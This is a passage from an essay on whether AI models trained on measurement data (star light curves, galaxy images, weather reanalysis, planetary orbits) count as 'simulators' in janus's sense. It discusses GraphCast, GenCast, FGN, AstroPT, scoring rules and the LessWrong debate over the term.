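Audenaert, Muthukrishna and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Foundation Models*, tried a related method on light curves, which record a star's brightness over time. They simulated 40,000 light curves from 2,000 stars and 17 instrument settings. Each setting multiplied the star's true brightness by a slowly changing factor and added a slowly changing offset, and the simulation also added random noise. Their model learned one description of the star and another of the instrument. With a tenth of the training data, they could predict the star's main property from its description at least as well as from an ordinary model's description. Some information about the star still leaked into the description of the instrument. The main results come from simulated stars with distortions of a known and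 simple form, so they show that separating the star from the instrument is possible in principle. Results on real data from NASA's TESS telescope were only preliminary.

Some human decisions about the data come after the telescope has recorded it. In *The Galaxy's Guide to the Tokenizer*, Sanjaripour, Smith and colleagues (2026) trained the same network on 640,000 galaxy images, using four different ways of turning an image into tokens. Astronomers had taken the images to choose targets for another survey, and the catalogue's brightness values came from software that fits models to the images. One tokenizer replaced each small patch of an image with the nearest of 512 learned patterns. With it, the network's internal description gave the best predictions of most physical properties, such as a galaxy's mass, but the reconstructed images lost faint structure. Another tokenizer preserved nearly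 all the detail but made the physical properties harder to predict from the network's internal description. The training procedures also differed, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the tokenizer's effect, but it suggests that the choice of tokens affects what a model learns from the same images.

AI systems may soon help design observations. *Toward decision-aware AI for LSST-scale time-domain astronomy* (2026) proposes software agents that compare observing plans in simulation before astronomers commit scarce telescope time. The next set of sky data would then depend partly on a model's predictions from the previous set.

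### Weather reanalysis

Most machine-learned weather models have trained primarily on reanalysis data, notably a dataset called ERA5, rather than directly on measurements, according to *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* (2025). A reanalysis is a reconstruction of past weather on a regular grid. Observations alone can't fill that grid, because stations, ships, aircraft and satellites leave gaps.

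To fill the gaps, meteorologists use a numerical weather model, a program that calculates later conditions from earlier ones using approximate laws of atmospheric motion. The model forecasts the conditions at a given moment, and a second procedure corrects the forecast using observations. In a much simplified example, the forecast for one grid point is 14 °C, a nearby thermometer reads 16 °C, and the procedure gives the thermometer a weight of one quarter. The reanalysis then records 14 + ¼ × (16 − 14) = 14.5 °C. If no observation affects that point, it records the forecast of 14 °C.

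The corrected state becomes the starting point for the next forecast. Hoffman, Privé and Bourassa (2017), in *Comments on "Reanalyses and Observations"*, write that this is what distinguishes the procedure from other ways of filling gaps. According to the American Meteorological Society's glossary, reanalyses include quantities with almost no direct observations, such as soil moisture over land.

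Parker doesn't think the use of forecasts makes reanalysis fundamentally different from observation. Forecasts can be accurate, and even temperature datasets accepted as observational fill their gaps with assumptions about how smoothly temperature varies. She thinks the most important difference is that scientists often understand errors in reanalyses less well than errors in observations. A manufacturer can check a thermometer against a standard and state its accuracy, such as ±0.15 °C, but no one has a complete and accurate picture of the atmosphere to check a reanalysis against. In 2016, many reanalyses came without any estimate of their uncertainty.

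Parker's argument is about whether the numbers are accurate enough to use, while the physics analogy concerns the rule that leads from one state to the next. In a reanalysis, a program that people wrote supplies part of that rule. Where observations are sparse, a network that predicts the next state well may have learned the program's approximation of the atmosphere, including its mistakes. People wrote the equations, but nobody chose a value such as 14.5 °C to communicate something, so reanalysis is still measurement data, although its designers have an unusually large role in it.

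Several groups have begun to train weather models on observations alone. Two of these models cover the whole globe: GraphDOP and *OCELOT* (2026), a prototype from the US weather agency NOAA that forecasts up to 12 hours ahead. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026) introduces ObsCast, a regional system whose forecasts for the first 18 hours match or exceed those of mainstream operational systems, although it directly predicts only conditions near the ground. *Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate* (2026) states that models trained only on observations should inherit fewer biases from numerical models but must handle sparse coverage and instruments of differing accuracy. Because observations still reflect the instruments that made them, *OCELOT* keeps information about each instrument and how it samples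 the atmosphere.

### Sensors pointed at people

Dashcam video is measurement data by the definition above, because a camera recorded the light that reached it. Its objects include drivers and pedestrians, whose decisions determine much of what happens next. The video also shows some authored data, such as road signs, advertisements and turn signals. The driver of the car carrying the camera is an object when the car's motion shows in the video, and also a designer, because steering the car points the camera.

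Market prices are closer to text. People, or programs acting for them, choose the offers that lead to each price, usually to make a trade rather than to express anything. But other traders can see these offers, so some traders place orders they intend to cancel, to give a false impression of demand. Such an order is fully authored, but the resulting price has no single author because it comes from many orders with different purposes.

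A single track in battlefield movement data can include both ordinary movement and deliberate messages. When a tracking device or radar records a column of vehicles, the column's path depends on orders, within the limits set by terrain and fuel. Most of the movement isn't meant for an observer, but if a commander sends the column north to make the enemy wrongly expect an attack there, the movement is a false message. The sensor data looks the same in either case. The data also depends on who designs the tracking system, since an army can put trackers on its own vehicles but has to observe the enemy's from a distance.

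In all of these cases, human choices affect data that nobody wrote. A model may therefore have to predict what people do without being given any text they wrote, but this does not settle whether it simulates them as agents.

### Measurements inside text

A table of experimental results in a scientific paper poses the opposite problem. An author typed the digits, but if the author was honest, an instrument determined them.

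Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI, uses cases like this in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) to argue that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it. He concludes that the task of predicting all the text on the internet doesn't stop getting harder at the level of the smartest person who wrote any of it. His simplest example is a list in which each entry gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the two primes. The writer picks 89 and 97, multiplies them, and writes "8633, 89, 97". A predictor that has seen only 8633 has to factor it to find 89. For primes with hundreds of digits, the multiplication is still easy, but no known method can factor the product in practice.

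Ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to write. Yudkowsky mentions the results sections of scientific papers and news reports of events that perhaps nobody could have foreseen. Their writers needed no foresight because they wrote after the event. He also applies the argument to mistakes. A person makes an error without trying, but a predictor has to know the person well enough to tell which error comes next. An actor can play someone's mistakes convincingly without being equally prone to them.

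A model's loss in predicting a printed measurement can be expressed in bits. Suppose a chemist reports the melting point of a new compound as 132.4 °C. A model that uses no information about melting points and treats all ten digits as equally likely has a loss of about 3.3 bits per digit, or 13.3 bits for the four. If the model uses data on similar compounds to narrow the value to a particular two-degree range, only 20 values remain, and the loss falls to 4.3 bits. The nine-bit reduction comes from knowledge of chemistry. A text predictor is therefore partly a measurement predictor, and training rewards it for learning about the things that instruments measured.

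A table of melting points still depends on its author. The chemist decided how far to round each number, whether to report the failed samples and whether to publish at all. Any typing error or fabricated value would also come from the chemist. The best prediction of a printed number therefore takes into account both the behaviour of the compound and the habits of people who publish melting points.

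Several readers on LessWrong criticised Yudkowsky's essay. One objected that it concludes that GPTs are not simulators, although the argument shows only that their training task is prediction. The objection is fair, and since janus defines simulators by that same training task, the argument doesn't count against the definition. Readers also disputed the claim that the task is harder than being a human. One pointed out that difficulty depends on the accuracy required, because predicting the signals from one's own retina well enough to live a normal life is easier than predicting internet text almost perfectly. By the same reasoning, predicting those signals almost perfectly would be far beyond any person, so text isn't the only kind of data that can take more than human ability to predict.

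A defender of the essay conceded that the lowest possible loss is a poor guide to the loss a particular system will reach. A model can spread its probability over plausible digits in a results table without predicting the experiment's outcome. The essay therefore shows what training rewards, but not how much physics a language model learns from printed measurements. These objections don't refute the more modest point that the world determined some elements of text and writers merely passed them on.

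### A scale for each role

The hard cases differ by degree in how large a part authors play, and they do so separately in each of the three roles, so they don't divide neatly into authored data and measurement data. The table lists them roughly in order, from the largest part for authors to the smallest.

| Record | Authors | People as objects | Designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | Chose almost every word | The author, indirectly, and anyone the author drew on | Whoever selected the book for the training data |
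| Results table in a paper | Chose what to print, but an instrument fixed the digits | None, if the experiment was on materials | The experimenters |
| Market prices | Some traders, when they place orders to send a signal | Everyone who trades | The exchange, which sets the rules and records the trades |
| Battlefield movements | Commanders, when they stage a feint | Soldiers and commanders | The armies that place the sensors |
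| Dashcam video | Makers of signs and drivers who signal | Drivers and pedestrians | Whoever mounted the camera and drove the car |
| Weather reanalysis | None | None | Meteorologists, whose equations fill the gaps |
| A star's brightness | None | None | The telescope's builders and the team that chose targets and timing |

People can play a small part in a record in one way and a large part in another. Weather reanalysis has no author, but its values depend more on equations people wrote than dashcam video does.

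Designers matter most for whether a model can recover a law of nature, because their instruments, selections and equations can supply regularities that the model learns instead of the law. People recorded as objects in the data matter for what appears in a rollout. For example, a model of traffic video could generate a reckless driver even if no one had ever described one. Authors matter for safety arguments that rely on what people put into writing, such as their values, their descriptions of good behaviour or the characters they invent. Dashcam video shows how people drive, but apart from the signs and signals in view, it doesn't state how they think they should drive.

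## How measurement predictors work and whether they meet the definition of a simulator

To train a model on any of these records, researchers choose what the model receives, what it must predict and how to score the prediction. These choices largely determine whether the model is a simulator. Nearly all measurement predictors meet janus's broad definition, but many fail the strict one, which requires scoring the error at each single step with a proper scoring rule. An appendix to janus's essay lists six properties of GPT and marks which of them other simulator-like systems share. The list also works as a test for models of galaxies and weather.

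### AstroPT: galaxy images as sequences

AstroPT is a model of galaxy images built to resemble a language model. Sanjaripour and colleagues cut images of 256 by 256 pixels, taken through three colour filters, into 1,024 patches of 8 by 8 pixels each. They put the patches in reading order, left to right and top to bottom. A network with 89 million parameters then learned to predict each patch from those before it.

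The form of the prediction depends on the tokenizer. The simplest tokenizer uses one linear formula to convert a patch into the network's internal format and another to convert the network's output back into a patch. With this tokenizer, the model predicts a single patch and gives no probabilities for alternatives.

With the tokenizer that replaces each patch with one of 512 learned patterns, the network outputs a probability for every pattern and is trained with log loss, as a language model is. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, but here it scores predictions of the patterns, not of the brightness values. Choosing one of 512 patterns takes 9 bits, so a whole image takes 9,216 bits, in place of 196,608 brightness values. A transition rule for these patterns can be perfect and still describe galaxies badly, because the patterns can misrepresent the original images. When Sanjaripour and colleagues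 converted the patterns back into images, they found cloudy areas around bright galaxy cores and small red structures that were absent from the originals.

A third tokenizer, based on a design called JetFormer, transforms the image in a way that can be exactly reversed. The network outputs a mixture of 256 bell curves for the next patch, and training maximises the probability of the original images, which minimises log loss on the measurements themselves. Training has to add noise and gradually reduce it, because otherwise the transformation can store information in detail too fine to see, and the model breaks down. The reconstructions were much closer to the originals, scoring 31.1 decibels on a standard measure of image similarity, against 23.6 for the 512 patterns. The same network design can therefore meet or fail the strict definition, depending on its tokenizer and loss.

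A program can generate an image of a new galaxy by drawing one patch at a time and feeding each patch back into the model, but the order of the patches isn't an order in time. The whole galaxy was there when the camera recorded it, and no patch caused the next. The probability of an image is a product of conditional probabilities whatever the order of the patches, so a perfect model that worked backwards from the bottom right corner would generate the same images with the same probabilities.

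Duraphe and colleagues compared this kind of training with masked training, in which the network reconstructs missing patches from the rest. They used 8.7 million images and networks of 1, 21 and 100 million parameters. At intervals during training, they froze each network and tested how well a linear formula could recover a galaxy's properties from the network's internal values. Apparent brightness became recoverable early in training and in the early layers. Redshift, the stretching of a galaxy's light that astronomers use to estimate its distance, became recoverable later and in deeper layers. The rate of star formation relative to the galaxy's mass was still weakly recoverable after one pass through the data.

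The order was the same for both training methods and all three sizes. This suggests that learning to generate an image patch by patch has little effect on which of these properties a network learns first. Both methods could produce similar knowledge of galaxies, even though only one naturally produces rollouts.

### GraphCast: one forecast at a time

Weather data, unlike a galaxy image, is ordered in time. *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) presents a weather model from Google DeepMind that takes the two most recent states of the global atmosphere, six hours apart, and predicts the state six hours later. Each state covers 1,038,240 grid points, about 28 kilometres apart at the equator. Each point has 227 numbers for quantities such as temperature, wind and humidity at different heights, for a total of about 236 million per state.

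GraphCast works directly on numbers, so it has no vocabulary and needs no tokenizer in the usual sense. The network transfers the numbers from the grid to a mesh of 40,962 points around the globe, passes information between mesh points in 16 rounds, and transfers the result back to the grid. It outputs a change, which a program adds to the latest state to get the next one. Feeding each new state back in for 40 steps gives a ten-day forecast.

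GraphCast has 36.7 million parameters, less than a sixth as many as the numbers in a single weather state. Its rule is therefore small relative to its state, as in physics and unlike GPT-2, whose rule is larger than its state. Each grid point contains the temperature itself, so the network doesn't need stored facts to work out what a name refers to.

Lam and colleagues trained GraphCast on 39 years of ERA5 reanalysis data, using mean squared error. At first they scored only one step. Later in training they ran the model on its own output for up to 12 steps, or three days, and averaged the error over all of them. They compared it with HRES, the leading conventional single forecast, which the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces by solving physical equations on a supercomputer. GraphCast was more accurate on 90.3 per cent of 1,380 combinations of variable, height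 and forecast length. HRES did better mainly in the stratosphere, where the training loss gave errors the least weight.

GraphCast's multi-step training stage departs from janus's strict definition, which concerns single-step error. Unlike a language model in prediction training, GraphCast receives its own forecasts as input, and the training program traces later errors back through earlier outputs. Training can therefore favour a slightly less accurate first step if that step reduces later errors.

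### Why squared error favours a storm that never happens

The loss function is the larger departure. *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (Ting, 2025) explains that squared error is a standard choice for continuous quantities. Cross-entropy is standard for classification, and the two losses reward different forecasts.

Let y be the outcome, μ its average given the input, and f a single forecast. The expected squared error is

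E[(y − f)²] = E[(y − μ)²] + (μ − f)².

The first term on the right is the variance of the outcome, which no forecast can reduce. The second is zero only when f equals μ, so the best forecast is the conditional mean, the average of all the outcomes that could follow this input. The split resembles the earlier one for log loss, but the penalty here depends only on the mean, so two situations with the same mean have the same best forecast even if their possible outcomes are completely different.

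Suppose a storm is about to turn, and is equally likely to end up 100 km west or 100 km east of its present course. A forecast that it will go straight is always wrong by 100 km, so its average squared error is 10,000 km². A forecast of either the western or the eastern track is exactly right half the time and wrong by 200 km the other half, so its average squared error is 20,000 km². The straight forecast has the lowest average squared error, even though the storm never goes straight.

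Huber loss, which Pan and colleagues used for their star models, doesn't remove the problem. It penalises large errors in proportion to their size instead of their square. If its threshold for a large error is well below 100 km, many positions between the two tracks score equally well, and slightly better than either real track.

A model trained on squared error can be interpreted as giving probabilities, because squared error is equivalent to log loss for a bell curve of fixed width centred on the forecast. A program could then draw outcomes from that curve, but the probabilities can be wrong. For the storm, the best-fitting curve is centred on the straight course with a standard deviation of 100 km, so 38 per cent of its draws fall within 50 km of that course, where the storm never goes.

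In two cases, squared error does not cause this problem. If the outcome is yes or no, coded as 1 or 0, its mean is the probability of yes, so squared error is a proper scoring rule. If the present state almost determines the next one, the mean is close to what will happen, so training a model of the frictionless pendulum with squared error would do no harm.

The atmosphere behaves a little like the pendulum over a few hours, but much less so over two weeks. GraphCast's forecasts become blurrier the further ahead they go, as fine detail averages out. Lam and colleagues found that training over more steps improved long-range accuracy but also increased the blurring. To check whether blurring alone explained GraphCast's advantage over HRES, whose equations don't blur, they blurred both models' forecasts in the way that most reduced the error. GraphCast was still better on 88 per cent of targets.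 It therefore forecasts well, but its longer forecasts aren't examples of possible weather.

*GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) describes another consequence, which affects wind speed. If the wind is equally likely to blow at 10 metres per second from the west or the east, its average velocity is zero, but its average speed is 10 metres per second. Calculating the speed from the averaged forecast therefore gives zero. GraphCast's wind speeds are much too low on average, while those calculated from individual GenCast forecasts have very little bias.

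### Training for a range of futures

GenCast is a probabilistic weather model, also from Google DeepMind. Like GraphCast, it predicts the next weather state from the previous two, but its steps are 12 hours long and it can produce many different forecasts from the same input. Price and colleagues trained it only on single-step predictions, using 40 years of ERA5 data from 1979 to 2018.

It is a diffusion model, a type best known for generating images. During training, a program adds random noise of a known size to the true next state, and the network learns to estimate the true state from the noisy one and the two earlier states. The network is again trained with a squared error, so its best estimate is an average, but it makes this estimate at every level of noise.

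The storm example shows why that helps. Suppose noise has put the storm's recorded position 30 km east of the straight course. If the noise is typically about 200 km, the recorded position is weak evidence, and the best estimate is 7 km east. With noise of 50 km, the best estimate is 83 km east, and with noise of 20 km, almost exactly 100 km, which is the real eastern track. To produce a forecast, a program starts with pure noise and repeatedly moves it towards the network's estimate while lowering the noise level. The forecast ends up on one of the storm's two real tracks, and the initial noise helps determine which. In theory, perfect estimates at every noise level determine the whole probability distribution, not just its mean.

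This takes more computation than GraphCast's single pass. Each 12-hour step needs 39 evaluations of the network, so a 15-day forecast of 30 steps needs 1,170 and takes about eight minutes on one of Google's processors. Running the forecast again with new noise gives another possible course of the weather, and a set of such forecasts is called an ensemble.

Price and colleagues compared ensembles of 50 GenCast forecasts with ENS, ECMWF's 50-member ensemble based on physical equations. GenCast was significantly better on 97.4 per cent of 1,320 targets. Its individual forecasts were as sharp as the reanalysis even after 15 days, but the average of 50 forecasts was blurry and looked like GraphCast's output, as expected mathematically. For Typhoon Hagibis, which struck Japan in October 2019, GenCast's predicted tracks were widely spread a week before landfall and converged as landfall approached.

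Running GraphCast from slightly different starting states produced an ensemble of forecasts, but it beat ENS on only 27 per cent of targets and was consistently overconfident. Varying the starting state doesn't make up for the fact that GraphCast predicts only one future from each state.

The way a dataset is made can affect the rule a model learns, as GenCast's choice of time step illustrates. Its training dataset, ERA5, was made by processing observations in 12-hour windows. Two states six hours apart can fall in the same window or in different ones, and changes within a window are less varied. A model with six-hour steps would have to learn a mixture of both kinds of change, although the atmosphere has no such windows. Price and colleagues chose 12-hour steps so that every prediction would cross from one window into the next.

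Google DeepMind's next model, FGN, replaced diffusion with a score designed for ensembles. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, trained it on the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. If X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast and y is the outcome, the score is

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

and lower is better. The first term penalises distance from the outcome. The second rewards draws for differing from each other, so a forecast doesn't gain by collapsing onto one value. For a single quantity, the score is strictly proper, which means that only the true probabilities give the best average.

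An honest forecast for the storm puts half its draws on each track. Its draws are on average 100 km from the outcome and 100 km from each other. The score is the first distance minus half the second, which is 50 km. A forecast that puts every draw on one course, whether straight on, west or east, scores 100 km on average.

A more direct way to get probabilities is to sort possible readings into bins and use log loss, as the time-series model Chronos does. If the bins for the storm are west, straight on and east, the honest forecast has a log loss of 1 bit. Log loss ignores the distance between bins, so it treats probability placed in a bin next to the correct one the same as probability placed far away, whereas CRPS gives a better score to probability placed closer to the actual reading.

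| Forecast for the storm | Average squared error (km²) | Average CRPS (km) | Average log loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on, with certainty | 10,000 | 100 | Infinite |
| West, with certainty | 20,000 | 100 | Infinite |
| West or east, 50 per cent each | 10,000 if scored by its mean, 20,000 if scored by a random draw | 50 | 1 |

The bottom row also shows why squared error is a poor way to judge a simulator. Even when the forecast distribution matches the true one, a single draw from it has, on average, twice the squared error of its mean, so a realistic rollout will score worse than a blurry one.

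FGN consists of four separately trained networks with about 180 million parameters each, while GenCast has about 57 million in total. At each six-hour step, a program draws 32 random numbers and uses them to adjust every layer of a network, which then computes the next state in one pass. Alet and colleagues report that a 15-day forecast takes just under a minute, an eighth of the time GenCast takes. In tests on 2023 weather, FGN outperformed GenCast on most measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones.

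However, the score applies to each variable at each location separately. Suppose the storm will bring rain to exactly one of two towns, with equal chance. A model that picks one of the towns at random has the right probabilities. A model that tosses a separate coin for each town gets the same CRPS at both, even though half of its forecasts show rain in both towns or in neither. The score therefore isn't proper for the weather as a whole.

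FGN mostly avoids such impossible combinations because of its design. The same 32 random numbers affect the entire globe, far too few to vary the weather independently at a million locations, so changes in different places tend to be correlated. Alet and colleagues found realistic combinations in most of the cases they examined, even though training did not directly reward this realism. They finished training with rollouts of up to eight steps, but the model produced good forecasts without this stage.

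### janus's six properties

janus regards "simulator" as a category with fuzzy boundaries and compares systems on six properties, all of which GPT has:

- Self-supervised: the data itself supplies the right answers during training.
- Converges to the simulation objective: training rewards the system for faithfully matching the transition probabilities of the data.
- Generates rollouts: the system naturally serves as a rule for moving a state forward in time.
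- Simulator differs from simulacra: the system doesn't correspond one to one with the things it simulates.
- Stochastic: the system outputs probabilities, so its rollouts can vary.
- Evidential: the system treats its input as partial evidence for an uncertain prediction, instead of carrying it forward by mechanical rules.

These are janus's marks for six of the ten systems in the table.

| System | Self-supervised | Simulation objective | Rollouts | Differs from simulacra | Stochastic | Evidential |
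|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transition function in model-based reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| BERT, a masked language model | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Diffusion models | Yes | Uncertain | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Physics | No | Not applicable | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Game of Life | No | Not applicable | Yes | Yes | No | No |

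Physics has only three of the six properties the table marks for GPT. The first two do not sensibly apply to physics, because nobody trained the laws of nature on data. Physics is also not evidential, because its laws act on the complete state, so there are no missing parts to infer. The table therefore measures how closely a model resembles GPT, and a model can lose one of these properties while becoming more like physics.

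The only other system with all six marks is the transition function of model-based reinforcement learning. An agent learns this function to predict how its surroundings will change after each possible action, and uses the predictions to plan. janus gives the function the same marks as GPT even though it normally works inside an agent, so the six properties describe a component, whatever is built around it.

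### How the measurement predictors score

The next table applies the six properties to the models of stars, galaxies and weather. The Chronos entry describes how that design would work if it were trained only on measurement data.

| Model | Self-supervised | Simulation objective | Rollouts | Differs from simulacra | Stochastic | Evidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos design, trained on measurements | Yes | Yes, for binned readings | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
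| GenCast | Yes | Yes, in the ideal case | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, to a limited degree |
| FGN | Yes | Partly, location by location | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, to a limited degree |
| GraphCast | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Star models of Pan and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| AstroPT with log loss | Yes | Yes, for patterns or pixels | Across the image, not in time | Yes | Yes | Yes |
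| AstroPT with single predicted patches | Yes | No | Across the image, not in time | Yes | No | Partly |
| Masked AstroPT | Yes | Depends on the loss | No | Yes | Depends on the loss | Yes |
| Contrastive encoder | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |

GenCast meets two criteria that janus did not mark as met for diffusion models in general. The first is generating rollouts in time. An ordinary image generator refines one picture from noise, and its refinement steps don't correspond to successive moments in the scene. GenCast completes a whole refinement for each 12-hour step and then feeds the result back in, so it does produce rollouts in time. The second is the simulation objective, where janus gave diffusion models a question mark. The denoising loss is minimized only when the estimates are right at every noise level, and those estimates determine the true probabilities, so a perfectly trained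 network seems to meet this criterion. A real network is only an approximation, as is any language model.

GraphCast gets the same marks as the Game of Life, plus one for self-supervised training and half a mark for evidence. It gets the half mark because its blurred output reflects what the input leaves uncertain, even though it gives no probabilities. Both systems produce one future from a given start. If the physics analogy means a fixed law acting on a large state, GraphCast fits it better than GPT does, but janus's strict definition excludes GraphCast.

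All of the generating models differ from their simulacra. GraphCast can predict the weather on a calm day or during a typhoon with the same parameters. The star models can likewise continue the light of a slowly or a quickly oscillating star. GraphCast's output doesn't identify typhoons, so Lam and colleagues found them by running a separate tracking program on the predicted pressure and wind.

Janus's essay names pixels among the data types a simulator can have, but it describes rollouts as movement through time, which doesn't fit models of still images. AstroPT can generate a galaxy image as a sequence from a learned rule, but the sequence doesn't represent change over time, so janus's comparison only partly applies. Text fits better, because writers usually produce sentences roughly in the order people read them, and a story's events often follow that order too.

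Someone could make a masked image model generate an image by repeatedly masking and filling patches, but its training doesn't specify an order for filling them. BERT doesn't meet the rollout criterion for the same reason.

Contrastive encoders most clearly fail to meet the definition of a simulator. Zhao and Ting describe the method as training a network to represent matched views of one object similarly and, optionally, unmatched views differently. The matched views could be spectra of one star from two different instruments. The network outputs a list of numbers that describes the star. It doesn't predict any measurements, so it has no predictions to feed back as input, and there is no simulated star distinct from the model.

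Zhao and Ting also explain in their review why astronomers build so many models of this kind. Astronomers usually want a description they can reuse for other tasks, such as estimating a star's temperature, and the training task is only a means to it. Even when a model learns by predicting the next reading, they may keep its internal description and never generate a rollout, whereas someone who buys access to a language model is paying for the rollouts.

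Weather models and language models differ more in the evidential column than the simple marks suggest. Forecasting generally has two stages. The first estimates the present state of the atmosphere from scattered observations, and the second predicts how that state will develop. Price and colleagues used conventional methods for the first stage and GenCast only for the second, so most of the inference is done before the network receives its input. The network still has to infer something, because even 84 numbers at each of a million grid points leave out much of the atmosphere. They found that giving it the previous state as well as the current one improved its forecasts.

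A language model has to do both jobs at once, and so do weather models that work from observations alone, such as GraphDOP. That makes these weather models more like GPT on janus's table and less like a law of nature acting on a complete state.

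## Whether predicting measurements recovers the underlying law

GraphCast and a conventional weather program can start from the same atmospheric conditions and produce similar forecasts for next week. The conventional program solves approximate equations of motion that its programmers wrote. GraphCast has only parameters that were adjusted during training to reduce its prediction error. Those parameters might encode the same law, or something different that usually gives similar forecasts. This matters for the physics analogy because janus claims that a better predictor comes closer to the law that generated its data.

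### A weak claim and a strong claim

Calling a model a simulator can mean two things. The weak claim, which is only about outputs, is that the model is the rule that produces each step of a text or weather forecast from the steps before it. The strong claim is that the network makes its predictions by internally representing the real process behind the data, such as a person thinking or air moving, and stepping that process forward in time.

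Tide tables illustrate the difference between predicting measurements and recovering the underlying law. Harbour authorities have long predicted water levels by adding regular waves fitted to past measurements at each port. This method gives accurate heights without calculating how water flows around the coast.

Any model that generates rollouts satisfies the weak claim, even one that predicts badly. janus makes a stronger claim about training, that the learned rule approaches the true one as the loss falls. Even this claim doesn't require the network to work like the process it predicts.

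### The dispute under janus's essay

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, read the essay as making the strong claim, and wrote in a review posted under it that its core thesis was wrong. He expected a simulator to learn how a system changes from one moment to the next, and to apply that rule repeatedly until it reached the time in question. He doubted that GPT-4 treats the world this way. A perfect simulation of the Earth, including the people who wrote the training data, would achieve a perfect loss, but it would need far more computation than any language model performs.

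One of Habryka's examples resembles Yudkowsky's list in which a product comes before its prime factors. A web page may show a hash, a code that nobody can practically turn back into the text it came from, followed by the text itself. The writer started with the text, so simulating the writer's actions in order doesn't help a model that has seen only the hash. Habryka thought that language models also answer hard arithmetic and geography questions mostly by ordinary problem-solving. He compared them to an actor who prepares without simulating the character's thoughts, either by reading up on a historical period or by solving a problem with modern knowledge and then inventing a way for the character to have solved it.

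When someone later wrote that nobody had disagreed with janus's essay, violet hour, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed to Habryka's objection.

Defenders of the essay replied that it had made only the weak claim. Zack M. Davis agreed that language models probably don't step a simulation forward, and suggested that janus could have chosen a better word than "simulators". But he thought Habryka had missed the point, which was that training a network to predict data turned out to copy intelligence from the data. Another defender said that the essay, read correctly, describes a model that contains only learned rules for how text changes, not a physical picture of the Earth.

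Habryka answered that the weak claim seemed to predict very little. He thought the fact that training scores language models on one token at a time explained more of what they do. A commenter objected that training also adjusts how the network processes early tokens to improve its predictions of later ones, and Habryka accepted that he had overstated the point.

Another defender had a reservation about the essay's phrase "GPT is a simulator", which they thought suggests that people know what happens inside GPT, and in particular that GPT has no hidden aims and will keep behaving like a simulator. The commenter preferred to say that GPT currently produces simulations.

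A commenter with a background in physics also compared language models with weather models. The commenter proposed calling a detailed calculation of a system's parts an "emulation" and reserving "simulation" for a learned imitation of its behaviour. The programs of national weather services are emulations in this sense, because they calculate how a great many cells of air affect one another. GraphCast finds regularities in past weather and applies them to today's, which takes much less computation. The commenter argued that a language model imitates human writers in the way GraphCast imitates the atmosphere. The commenter expected the imitation to be rough, because the human brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses and language models of the time had at most about 10¹² parameters.

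This comparison makes the weak claim easier to test. A model that relies on past regularities should predict well while the weather behaves as it has before, but climate change could make it less accurate. The commenter added that success outside the training conditions requires luck, because the training data must happen to include everything important in the new conditions.

### Two laws that fit the same planets

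Researchers often know the law behind physical data, so they can generate data from that law, train a model on the data, and compare the model with the law under any conditions they choose, including ones absent from the training data. Nobody can check a language model's rule this way, because nobody knows the true law of text.

The planets show why such conditions matter. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that T² = a³ for every planet of the Sun, where T is the planet's orbital period in years and a is its distance from the Sun in multiples of the Earth's distance. Isaac Newton's theory of gravity implies a more general rule, T² = a³/M, where M is the mass of the star in multiples of the Sun's mass. The planet's mass is too small to matter here.

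| Planet | Mass of star | Distance | Period from T² = a³ | Period from T² = a³/M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1 | 1.000 | 1.00 years | 1.00 years |
| Mars | 1 | 1.524 | 1.88 years | 1.88 years |
| Jupiter | 1 | 5.203 | 11.87 years | 11.87 years |
| A planet of a heavier star | 2 | 1.000 | 1.00 years | 0.71 years |

For planets of the Sun, M is 1 and the two rules are identical. A model trained on the solar system would have the same loss with either rule, and centuries of further observations of the same planets wouldn't distinguish them. One planet orbiting a star with twice the Sun's mass would, because Kepler's rule makes its year 41 per cent too long. A general preference for simple rules wouldn't lead the model to the correct one, because Kepler's rule, which omits M, is simpler.

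### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts orbits has learned Newton's law. They simulated ten million planetary systems with one to ten planets. The stars had between half and five times the mass of the Sun, so the data included variation in stellar mass, which the solar system lacks. Each system became a sequence of 1,000 positions, recorded either every week or every six months. Vafa and colleagues sorted each coordinate into one of 7,000 bins and used log loss to train a transformer, the kind of network that GPT uses, to predict the next position. The network had 109 million parameters and trained on 20 billion tokens.

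The model's predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position on systems that were not in its training data. It could also generate long, accurate orbits. By the standard of the weak claim, it was an excellent simulator of planetary motion.

Under Newton's law of gravitation, the force between two bodies is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a network that predicts orbits by computing forces should need only a few examples to learn to report those forces. They took a network trained to predict orbits and trained it further on orbits from our solar system, supplying the correct force at 1 per cent of the positions. Its force predictions for the remaining positions were poor.

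They next trained it to report the strength of the force in about 10,000 systems and ran a program that searches for a formula to fit the network's answers. On five different samples of systems, the search returned five different formulas, none of which made physical sense. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and three left out the distance. When a simple model received the true masses and positions in place of the network's internal values, the same search recovered Newton's formula, so the search could find it.

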